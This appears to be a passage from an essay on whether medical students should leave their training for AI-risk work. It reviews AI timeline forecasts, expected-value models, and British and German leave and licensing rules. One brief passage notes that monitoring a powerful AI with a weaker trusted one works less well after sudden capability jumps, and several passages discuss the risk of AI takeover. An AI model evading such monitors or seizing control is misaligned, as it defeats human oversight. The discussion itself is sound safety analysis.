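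Lawsen's reply about junior years applies much more to a doctoral student in machine learning than to a medical student. The doctoral student graduates with several years' research experience. A medical student who moves to AI after her training is still a beginner. She has postponed her junior years without shortening them, so Todd's objection applies to her almost in full.

### When training already counts as work

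Lawsen also argued that a doctorate is not all delay, and compared it to an entry-level research job. In the second year of his doctorate, Collin Burns published a paper that Lawsen admired, and Lawsen thought that Alex Turner's thesis should count for something too. The comparison fits American doctoral students less well, because they often spend their first year or two in classes.

Suppose an American doctorate takes six years, two of classes followed by four of research, and that the research is as useful as an ordinary job. The doctorate then delays the student's useful work by only two years. At a 10 per cent yearly chance that AI transforms the world, she keeps 81 per cent of her career's value, so the degree needs to multiply her later impact by about 1.2, instead of the 1.9 needed for a six-year delay.

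*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, argues that most papers have no effect. Academics often lack the computing power to study the largest AI systems, and they can't always tell which problems matter to the companies building them. They can show that an idea works on a smaller system, but someone with more computing power then has to take it up. This is one person's experience, and one reader of the essay still recommended a doctorate to anyone who wants to do research, calling it the easiest way to get funding.

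Lawsen had already acknowledged that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from enlarging today's best systems, which are harder to work on in a university. Doctoral research may therefore be least useful when time is shortest. He also pointed out that a student isn't guaranteed a topic relevant to AI safety, and that starting a doctorate before checking whether the job requires one looks like a mistake. The writer who left the German doctorate says that machine learning employers care much more about good work than about degrees, and that the people leading interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI systems) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

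Where a career does require a doctorate, though, someone who skips it to start work six years earlier has to enter a different career. That career could be better or worse than the first by far more than the value of six extra years of work.

A medical student does little work on AI while she trains, whereas students of law or economics can choose some relevant topics. So two courses of the same length may delay a student's work on AI by quite different amounts.

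### What forecasters expect

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from several groups of experts and found that each had different weaknesses and none seemed especially reliable. Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. The groups forecast different events, so their dates can differ by decades without any real disagreement.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10 per cent chance on either side. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of such AI within five years.

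Ord also reproduces a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for believing in short timelines. He considered 2028 the single most likely year, but gave only a 27 per cent chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. The forecast puts 28 per cent of the probability in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent in everything later.

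Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also predict earlier milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave forecasts for it in August. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would not happen before October 2070. All three assumed that development would go as fast as technically possible.

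The longest timelines here come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of an expert panel in April and May. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks that don't require physical work, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 80 per cent gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 per cent by those years. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had a slightly earlier median of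 2047.

The table applies these forecasts to a student who started in autumn 2026. A six-year training ends in late 2032 and a twelve-year one in late 2038. Where forecasters published only a few dates, some percentages are rough estimates interpolated between those dates. The Metaculus date comes from the site's list of questions in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is explained below.

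| Forecast | What has to arrive | Published dates | Chance before a six-year training ends | Chance before a twelve-year training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | higher than 35–65% | higher still |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | median November 2027, 90% by April 2030 | over 90% | over 90% |
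| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | median January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | 50–90% | 50–90% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | median January 2030, 90% by October 2070 | 50–90% | 50–90% |
| Kokotajlo, as quoted by Ord in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030 | about 63% | almost 80% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, by the site's own tests | median October 2032 | about 50% | over 50% |
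| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | median 2038 | about 25% | about 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as the panel defined it | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 | well under 20% | about 20% |

An Automated Coder would not by itself end the usefulness of human work on AI risk, so a student should add some time to the figures in those rows before using them as *h*. The expert panel's AGI may be too late a milestone, because a system might be able to take over long before it could outperform nearly all professionals in every non-physical occupation at a reasonable price. Ord chose his milestone with careers in mind, because he thinks most plans should have their effect before AI changes civilisation. It is probably the best match for a medical student's question.

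### Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts in the delay model

On Ord's forecast, a student with forty working years ahead keeps roughly 70 per cent of her expected useful years after a six-year delay and about half after twelve, so the training must multiply her impact by about 1.4 or 1.9 respectively to make up for the lost years. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, she keeps about 55 per cent after six years and 35 per cent after twelve, which raises the multipliers to about 1.8 and 2.8. These figures depend on how the probabilities are spread over the later decades. They also leave out the growth of the field and any value that work might have after AI arrives.

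The two men's medians are eight years apart, but the multipliers for a six-year training differ by only about 30 per cent. A student could easily misjudge her fit for AI research by more than that, so the comparison strongly supports Lawsen, at least for someone whose timelines fall between theirs.

Ord reasons similarly about a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. He also counts doctorates and major career changes as projects that take years to produce results. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after considering them. But he agrees with Todd that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and says that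 in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November, after METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast also plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model.

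They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

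Lifland and his colleagues tried several ways of extending recent trends. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, while a trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because several methods draw on recent data about a single company. Lifland and his colleagues warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

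Others read the same report more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says that METR's conclusion didn't surprise him and that people making large changes to their forecasts should have made many of them months earlier. He also notes Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress from the published report. That is a serious gap, because anyone extending the trend has to assume that nothing will slow it.

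*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, disputes the forecasts most directly. Naam looked at data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which a computer can usually mark right or wrong. He found that AI managed much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts imply. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasters' trends predicted.

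METR and Naam could both be right. METR estimated the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, while Naam measured the length of tasks that AI can complete at two other companies. AI could speed up research a good deal by doing thousands of short tasks, even if it failed at most long ones. But if fully automated research requires AI to manage projects that last for months, Naam's data are a good reason to expect it after 2027.

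The record of earlier forecasts gives some support to the faster ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most, including his own, had been too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

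In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. An expert can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

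### What short timelines mean for a student who leaves

If the November forecast is right, a student who began a six-year degree in autumn 2026 may well see AI automate all white-collar work before she finishes her second year. Finishing the degree would then do little for her work on AI risk. But a three-year computing degree and most doctorates would also end too late. Very short timelines therefore favour doing something useful within months over switching to another long course.

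A student who can contribute now loses a great deal by waiting. One who would need several years of study before she could help probably won't affect the outcome if AGI comes in 2027, whether or not she leaves her training. Her choice matters mainly if AGI comes later. She would then have more time than the November forecast suggests, and how much finishing her training delays her would depend on how long each route takes to make her useful.

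Forecasts also change much faster than anyone can complete a degree. A medical student could read more than twenty quarterly forecast updates before graduating. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027. He had earlier moved his median for AI that could replace almost all remote workers in the other direction, from 2027 to somewhat later.

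If she gives equal weight to Ord's forecast and the one by Kokotajlo that Ord quotes, the chance that AI transforms the world is about 44 per cent before she finishes a six-year degree and about 64 per cent before she finishes twelve years of training. She will probably qualify as a doctor before that happens, but probably not as a specialist. Both forecasts are older than METR's report on Anthropic, and Kokotajlo now expects the change sooner, so the chances may well be higher.

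## Planning for early or late arrival of transformative AI

A student who wants to plan around AI needs more than the chance of each arrival date. She also needs to estimate how much good she could do if AI arrived then. Multiplying the two gives each scenario its weight:

weight = probability of the scenario × difference she can make in it

Suppose a trainee gives early arrival a 60 per cent chance and late arrival a 20 per cent chance. She could do only one unit of good if it comes early, but would have time to do ten if it comes late. Multiplying chance by good done gives an expected 0.6 units for early arrival and 2 for late arrival, so late arrival should shape her plan more, even though it is only a third as likely.

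In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor call the second factor "leverage". They use the word more broadly than the Berlin student did, to include how crowded the field is and how much danger there is to remove. They compare worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, which can represent early, middle and late arrival. They present this as a rough note and warn that they are less confident in it.

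### Reasons to give early arrival extra weight

Benjamin Todd gives the example of someone who thinks early, middle and late arrival are equally likely but puts 70 per cent of their effort into the early case and 15 per cent into each of the others. That split makes sense if the same work matters about 4.7 times as much in the early case, and if each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount of progress.

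Crowding alone could produce a difference of that size. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If the AI safety field grew at those rates from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, it would become two to six times as large, and one more worker would add correspondingly less. Governments would also have had eight more years to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it.

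People also know more about the systems they would face if transformative AI arrived early. MacAskill and Taylor think one of today's leading American companies would very likely build it. By 2035 other companies may have overtaken them, and by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead. Research on today's systems could become obsolete in the meantime.

The danger is probably greater in fast scenarios. Several methods for controlling a powerful AI use a weaker, trusted one to monitor it, and these work less well if capabilities jump suddenly. One counterargument is that today's systems learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align. MacAskill and Taylor still think the risk of a takeover is higher if AI arrives early. But a higher risk is a reason to work on early arrival only if people can reduce that risk.

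People who prepare for early arrival can change plans if it doesn't happen, but nobody can prepare for a date that has passed. Suppose a hundred people work on AI safety, and transformative AI will arrive in either five or ten years. If they split their effort evenly from the start, the five-year case gets 250 person-years of work. If AI has not arrived by then, all hundred turn to the ten-year case, which ends up with 750. To give each case 500, they would have to spend the first five years entirely on the earlier one.

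In an interview Robert Wiblin published for 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord agreed that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected. He still argued for a balanced mix of projects across the community, partly because people can't postpone every kind of work until they know transformative AI will arrive late.

### Reasons to plan for later arrival

Ord's essay for Forethought lists projects that produce benefits only after several years, including starting a research field, founding an organisation, training promising students, rising through the ranks of a government, doing a doctorate and making a major career change. Leaving medicine for a computing degree is therefore also a bet that transformative AI will arrive later.

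Slow projects can grow very large, and ten years can be long enough for a small start to matter. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close, but many people who work on the largest risks have since told him that it inspired them to do so. These examples are all successes, and a fair estimate of what slow projects achieve would also include the organisations that closed and the books that few people read.

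Junior people have the most to gain from extra time. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said that someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Around 2016 he called for more people to work on AI, and he says those who did are now often senior in non-profits, safety teams or governments. He stayed with effective altruism and almost wishes he had followed his own advice.

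Politics may improve too. Ord thinks unemployment could reach double digits by 2035 and that public feeling about AI could then be very strong, which would make new kinds of regulation possible. MacAskill and Taylor add that backing a candidate for a junior office makes more sense if the candidate has time to rise to a more powerful one. But delay could also make matters worse. People who warned about AI may lose credibility if nothing dramatic happens for years, and those with friends at today's leading companies may have no such contacts in a government project or in China.

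Some of this work has to start long before it is needed. Forethought gives the example of building a strong community of AI safety researchers in China, which would probably take many years and would matter most if transformative AI arrives late. If everyone waits to see whether it arrives early, they may start too late.

MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values hold power, and that those people avoid serious mistakes in working out their values and reconciling them with other people's.

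| Arrival | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but both rate the 2035 future highest. Taylor values it at about 1.3 times the 2027 future, and MacAskill at about 1.5 times. Early arrival leaves less time to stop a small group from seizing power, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. On these estimates, a researcher would have to lower the risk of a takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as lowering it by one point in the 2035 case.

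This correction is small compared with the two- to sixfold effect of crowding, and MacAskill and Taylor admit that a slightly different model could easily reverse the order. They conclude that experienced people who can start direct work now should probably focus on early arrival, and that donors should aim closer to 2035 because organisations need time to spend large sums well. For work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, they tentatively favour dates around 2045.

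### Rushing into research or building foundations

A university freshman used made-up numbers to compare two options. The first was to study machine learning full-time and try to contribute as soon as possible to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The second was to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The freshman treated early and middle arrival as equally likely and left out late arrival.

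| Path | Good done if arrival is early | Good done if arrival is in the middle | Expected good at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush into research | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Build foundations | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Rushing scores only 2 in the middle case because the freshman would have used up savings without gaining much depth. Building foundations scores much higher at equal odds, and it still scores 10 against 4.4 for rushing if early arrival has an 80 per cent chance. Rushing is better only when that chance is above about 91 per cent.

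Most of this result comes from the 50, which makes a well-prepared person 25 times as useful as an unprepared one. If *X* is the good done by building foundations in the middle case, and the other payoffs stay the same, the two paths are equal when the chance of early arrival is

(*X* − 2) ÷ (*X* + 3)

| Good done by building foundations if arrival is in the middle | Rushing wins if the chance of early arrival is above |
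|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |

If early and late arrival are equally likely, the better choice changes from rushing to staying at a value of 7. A student who believes that foundations would make her three times as useful gets a value of 6 and should rush, while one who believes they would make her four times as useful gets 8 and should stay. Few first-year students could estimate the factor precisely enough to tell three from four.

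The example also assumes that someone who rushes can't go back to university. If she could return after a failed attempt and still do 45 units of good in the middle case, rushing would be the better choice whenever early arrival was more likely than not. If she could do only 25 units after returning, she would need to be about 83 per cent sure of early arrival. Being able to change plans later can therefore matter as much as the forecast.

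The freshman's 50 units of good may not apply to a medical student, because they come from years of study and field-building that bear directly on AI. If six years of medicine would leave her able to do only 5 units of good in AI, and early and late arrival are equally likely, rushing has the higher expected value, at 3.5 units against 2.5 for medicine. Studying computing might do more good than either. Late arrival is a reason to prepare thoroughly, but it favours medicine only if medicine is good preparation for the work she wants to do.

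She should also avoid counting the same advantage twice. The payoffs should already reflect that fewer people will be working on AI risk if AI arrives early, so she shouldn't give early arrival extra weight for that reason.

### Todd's three scenarios and the stage of a career

Todd plans around three scenarios, which he also described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from the same month. In the fastest, the leading companies automate AI research within one to four years, as they predict. AI systems then improve their successors, perhaps making five years' progress in a year or less, and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030. In the middle scenario, shortages of computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. Progress may then depend on building many more chips, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of that decade. In the slowest, current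 methods stop improving or cost too much to scale up, and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades.

In May, Todd thought the slowest scenario was increasingly unlikely but still possible. Two people who agree on how likely each scenario is can still have good reasons to choose differently.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that younger people should generally focus on somewhat slower scenarios, while established people who can't increase their influence much can concentrate on the fastest ones. Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that people in key government jobs and at the leading AI companies should focus more on very early arrival, and secondary-school pupils more on later arrival, even if they all have the same forecast.

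A person's best year for impact is the one in which her growing ability to help, multiplied by the falling value of extra help, is highest, though Todd describes it as the point where the two curves cross. Suppose a student's influence would grow tenfold in ten years, AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, and her work has no value after it arrives. If the field grows by 10 per cent a year, a year of her work a decade from now is worth about 1.3 times as much as a year today. If the field grows by 20 per cent a year, it is worth slightly more than half as much. A hundredfold gain in influence would make waiting worthwhile in both cases. Tenfold is the lower end of Todd's range, so his argument for patience is weaker than it first appears for anyone who doesn't expect an exceptional career.

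The table again uses invented payoffs to show how the same forecast can lead three people to different choices. All three give early arrival a 40 per cent chance, middle arrival 40 per cent and late arrival 20 per cent. For the first-year student, preparing means taking a relevant degree; for the final-year student, finishing medicine before she moves; and for the specialist, retraining for three years. The specialist already advises a government on biological risks and could immediately start working on those that AI makes worse.

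| Person | Good done by starting now (early, middle, late) | Good done by preparing first (early, middle, late) | Expected good: start now | Expected good: prepare first | Starting now wins if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 1, 3, 3 | 0, 15, 20 | 2.2 | 10 | 93% |
| Final-year student | 2, 6, 8 | 1, 8, 12 | 4.8 | 6 | 73% |
| Specialist | 20, 20, 15 | 2, 24, 22 | 19 | 14.8 | 22% |

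In the last column, middle arrival is always twice as likely as late arrival. If the chance of early arrival is between 22 and 73 per cent, the specialist should start now and both students should prepare.

Todd suggested on The Cognitive Revolution that everyone should plan over at least five or ten years. His planning period extends to the years when a person could do the most good, which may include some after AGI arrives. He said that someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive makes up for the lost time in roughly four or five years. That is slightly optimistic, because someone with only five years in total would need a 25 per cent gain to make up for it. He added that many people can gain more than 20 per cent, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

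On a ten-year plan, a first-year student with six years of medicine ahead of her would have only four years left to work after qualifying. To make up for the delay, the degree would have to make each of those years 2.5 times as valuable as a year of the work she could do now. If her alternative is a three-year computing degree, each year after medicine would have to be 1.75 times as valuable as a year of work after the computing degree. On a five-year plan, she would not finish medicine in time.

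If she started in autumn 2026, she would graduate in late 2032, just as AI research becomes automated in Todd's middle scenario. A student who wants to work on AI would only be a beginner in the field by then, so she has a strong reason to start learning something more relevant sooner, while one who wants to work on pandemics has a better reason to stay. Either could still help a little in the fastest scenario, for example by organising a student group or assisting with research in the holidays.

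A final-year student with a year to go needs a much smaller benefit to justify finishing. On a ten-year plan, the last year makes up for the time it takes if it makes the following nine about 11 per cent more valuable. On a five-year plan, it must make the other four 25 per cent more valuable. She could give up a lot by staying if she has an offer of important work that can't wait, but most students don't have one. Specialist training is a separate decision. With another six years of training ahead, she would be in a similar position to the first-year student, except that her alternative would be to start work as a qualified doctor.

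**A qualified specialist** has already finished such training, but she is established only if her experience helps with the problem she wants to work on. An infectious-disease consultant who advises a health ministry might be able to help within weeks if AI makes biological attacks easier. A dermatologist who wants to study alignment has savings and a profession, but she is nearly as much of a beginner as the first-year student and should take the middle scenario more seriously than her age suggests.

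If the dermatologist stays in medicine, she can donate instead. On MacAskill and Taylor's reasoning, her money would probably do most good if AI arrives closer to 2035, because organisations would have had time to grow and might be able to hire AI systems as safety researchers. She can therefore save some of it until there are better ways to spend it, though she would lose the chance to use those savings if AI arrived in 2027.

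## Leaving partway: remaining costs, exit points and insurance

A medical student can't recover the years she has already spent, so her decision depends on the time and money she still has to put in and what she would get for them. Gregory Lewis accepts this, and wrote that a qualification can be a poor choice at the start but a more reasonable one partway through, when less time and money are still needed. He listed this among several reasons for staying in medicine, and didn't give it the asterisk he used to mark reasons he usually distrusts.

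But as Lewis told High Impact Medicine, advice on entering medicine and advice on leaving it have to be consistent. Suppose a degree takes six years, and each year of study takes the place of a year of other useful work. Telling a 17-year-old not to start is right only if the finished degree is worth less than six years of that work, and telling a student to stay after her first year is right only if it is worth more than five. Both can be right only if the degree is worth between five and six years, which is unlikely. After the fifth year, only one year of study remains, so "don't start" and "finish" are both right if the degree is worth anywhere between one year and six.

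### A first-year and a final-year student

Suppose two medical students in Berlin have the same views about AI. One has five years of training left and the other has one. Each would have to spend a year without useful output to find out whether she can get a job that reduces AI risk, and has a 25 per cent chance of getting one. A year in such a job does 10 units of good. A doctor who donates some of her salary does 2 units a year, and someone in an ordinary job without a medical licence does 1. AI has a 10 per cent chance each year of making all later work irrelevant, and both students have about forty years until retirement. These numbers are invented, and medical training is assumed to make no difference to the chance of getting a job in AI.

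| Plan | Expected good, first-year student | Expected good, final-year student |
|---|---|---|
| Leave for good and try to get into AI | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Take a year's leave to try, and return if it fails | 29.9 | 34.1 |
| Finish medicine, then try | 20.7 | 31.8 |

If the only choices are leaving for good and finishing, the first-year student should leave and the final-year student should finish. The first-year student does better by leaving if her chance of a useful job is above 4 per cent. For the final-year student, the threshold is 44 per cent.

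These thresholds depend heavily on AI arriving fairly soon. If AI never made their work moot, the thresholds would rise to 37 and 79 per cent. A first-year student who expects slow progress and has poor odds of a job in AI could therefore reasonably stay in training, even if she ranks AI above every other problem.

A year's leave ranks best for both students. It helps the final-year student a great deal, because if she fails she is only a year away from her licence. The first-year student gains very little from being able to return, since her licence would still be five years away.

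### What medical schools allow

Some British medical schools would allow a year like this. Kent and Medway Medical School (KMMS) lists employment opportunities among the common reasons for taking time out. KMMS's *Interruption of Studies/Intermission Procedure for the Bachelor of Medicine Bachelor of Surgery* (2024) normally limits the leave to one academic year, or two for health or parental reasons. Marks from completed years carry over, but a student who stops in the middle of a year normally has to start that year again, so she loses least by leaving just after finishing one. She gets no loan or bursary while she is away, though she can still use the library. If she doesn't re-enrol on the agreed date, doesn't ask for an extension and can't be reached, KMMS treats her as having withdrawn on the day her leave began.

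St George's in London is stricter. Its draft policy allows interruptions only for significant personal events outside the student's control, such as illness or unavoidable family commitments (SGUL, 2021). An offer from an AI safety organisation would probably not qualify. Students away for more than a year may have to repeat clinical placements because their skills have faded, and the school may charge for some of the extra training.

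A series of breaks can also use up the time a school allows for the whole degree. KMMS sets a limit of ten years, with some exceptions. Edge Hill University's *Regulatory Procedures for Bachelor of Medicine Bachelor of Surgery* normally allows eight years for a five-year course, including repeated years.

In Germany, the statute on student affairs at Berlin's medical school, Charité (2004), allows leave for full-time employment. The school normally grants one semester at a time, and more than two in a row only in exceptional cases. *Leave of absence*, from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, one of Charité's two parent universities, gives a similar limit. Charité students normally can't take leave in their first semester, or in their second if their course has restricted admission and admits students only once a year. The student with the most to gain from leaving early may therefore have to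 wait until her second year to try other work and still be able to return.

German leave is more flexible in one respect. A student at Charité can't attend classes while she is on leave, but she can still sit separate examinations if she had already met the conditions for them. She could work on AI and still make some progress towards her degree. But MHH (2023), Hannover's medical school, warns its students that state student aid stops during a semester of leave, so she would need another source of income.

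Foreign students have less freedom to try a year away, because the break could become permanent. A student on a British visa who interrupts her course for more than 60 days has to leave the country unless she has another right to stay. KMMS warns that she may not automatically get the document she needs to return, and that the school will withdraw her if she doesn't get it. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Semester of leave* tells students to contact the Immigration Office before they apply.

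### Exit points before and after graduation

Ryan Carey suggested that longtermist medical students who weren't suited to work on biological risk could go straight into a job, start a project or take a master's. But he told them to check for visa problems first. Many master's courses require an undergraduate degree, and so do work visas for some countries. He thought it was often worth leaving with a bachelor's in medical science where a school offers one.

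Staying to finish such a degree can be a quicker route to a computing qualification than leaving at once. A British student one year away from finishing could complete the degree and then take a one-year master's that introduces graduates of other subjects to computing, which would take two years in total. If she left immediately and started a computing degree, she would need three. The longer degree would teach her more computing, so the master's suits someone who wants to work on policy or operations better than someone who wants to do technical research.

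The medical course at Charité has no equivalent exit. According to Akkreditierungsrat, the German accreditation council, it consists of ten semesters worth 30 credits each, followed by a practical year, and ends in a state examination. A student who stops after eight semesters has 240 credits, more than the 180 usually needed for a bachelor's, but no degree. She can ask to have her credits counted towards a degree in another subject, but the new course's examination committee normally decides how many to accept, and a computing department is unlikely to accept many credits in anatomy.

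Other trainings have better exit points. A law student in England has a bachelor's degree before she starts her qualifying work. American doctoral students can often leave with a master's.

A student can also start working on AI while still in medical school. The Berlin student thought that some medical schools demand only 20 to 30 hours a week, while others routinely demand 60 or more. A student at one of the lighter schools could spend a day or two a week on AI without asking permission.

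She can also qualify and then stop before specialising. The table shows what she would have at each point.

| Where she stops | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| During the first year | No degree, though some schools may grant leave | No degree, and normally no leave yet |
| Halfway | Sometimes a bachelor's in medical science | Credits but no degree |
| At graduation | A medical degree, with the first foundation year still to do | A medical degree, and she can apply for a full licence |
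| A year after graduation | Full registration, if she has completed the foundation year | The same licence, and a year's salary if she has worked |

British doctors have a good reason not to stop at graduation. They do their first foundation year on provisional registration, which the General Medical Council (GMC) limits to 1,125 days. According to the GMC's *Time limit on provisional registration*, a doctor who uses up the 1,125 days comes off the register and can't apply for provisional registration again. A doctor who leaves the programme can avoid using up days by giving up her registration until she returns. The GMC sets no limit on the gap between graduating and starting the foundation year, but the Foundation Programme has different criteria for graduates who wait more than two years, according to the GMC's *When should I apply for provisional registration?*

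Full registration is much easier to put aside. Doctors pay no annual fee while they are off the register and no restoration fee if they return (GMC, *Giving up your licence to practise or registration*). Restoring registration usually takes one to three months (GMC, *Restore your registration*). A returning doctor may at first have to work somewhere that provides supervision and training (GMC, *Are there any restrictions on where you can work?*). Family doctors returning to practice in England or Wales must also go through a refresher scheme (GMC, *Do I need to restore with or without a licence?*).

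A British final-year student who wants a lasting fallback should therefore count two remaining years instead of one. In the example above, leaving then becomes the better choice once her chance of getting a useful AI job reaches about 32 per cent, rather than 44, even if her foundation year counts as a year of ordinary medical practice. In Germany, students can get a full licence straight after the degree. The licence doesn't expire, though the authorities can revoke it.

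### Leaving is easier than going back

A student can leave medical school by filling in a form, but to return after her leave of absence has run out, she usually has to compete for a place again, and the school may not count the years she has already done. Charité fills its places through a national admissions procedure, so she can't simply ask her old professors to take her back. Someone who can't decide therefore has some reason to stay a little longer, because she can still leave next year.

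How much that is worth depends on what she would return to. In the example, a final-year student whose attempt to work on AI fails can expect to do about 16 units of good if she returns to medicine and 9 if she doesn't. For the first-year student, the figures are about 10 and 9. The final-year student should therefore go to some trouble to protect her place, whereas the first-year student could give hers up for a good job offer that she couldn't defer.

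Staying can also close off choices, because a student may drift into clinical work, as the Berlin student feared. A student who puts off leaving for a year can easily put it off again the next year. By then, useful jobs in AI may be harder to get or may no longer exist. She can guard against drift by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as an offer of a paid research post before the next academic year.

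### The licence as insurance

A professional licence is a form of insurance. It lets its holder earn a living if her attempt at AI work fails, if donors stop funding that work or if she changes her mind about the risk, but she has to finish her remaining years of training to get it.

Carey got little from the insurance of a medical qualification. After qualifying, he worked for about two years and, by his account, saved roughly a year's living costs. He left Australia to study, kept up his registration for another year by travelling back to practise briefly, and then realised he wasn't going to return to medicine. Those savings are little compensation for the six years he thinks he lost by not leaving medical school early, and he could have saved as much in many other jobs.

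But Carey succeeded in getting into AI safety, so he never needed the insurance. He would probably value it more if no one had hired him. An American commenter on the Berlin student's post pointed out that a doctor can take a year off for a risky project and then return to medicine, which is harder in most other fields. Some American family doctors earn a decent living seeing patients only two days a week, which would leave three days for AI work, even unpaid. These are advantages for someone who already has a licence, but an American who has just started college is more than ten years away from them.

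A first-year student in Taiwan, who posts as Jack, wanted to work on risks of vast suffering, especially from AI. He was studying computing and medicine together, which would take eight years instead of four, and leaned about 70 per cent towards dropping medicine. His main fear was that he would graduate in computing, find no job or grant in effective altruism, and work on unrelated things until he retired. The alternative he considered was to practise as a doctor or dentist for about ten years, save most of an income he put at around $150,000 a year, and then pay for his own research.

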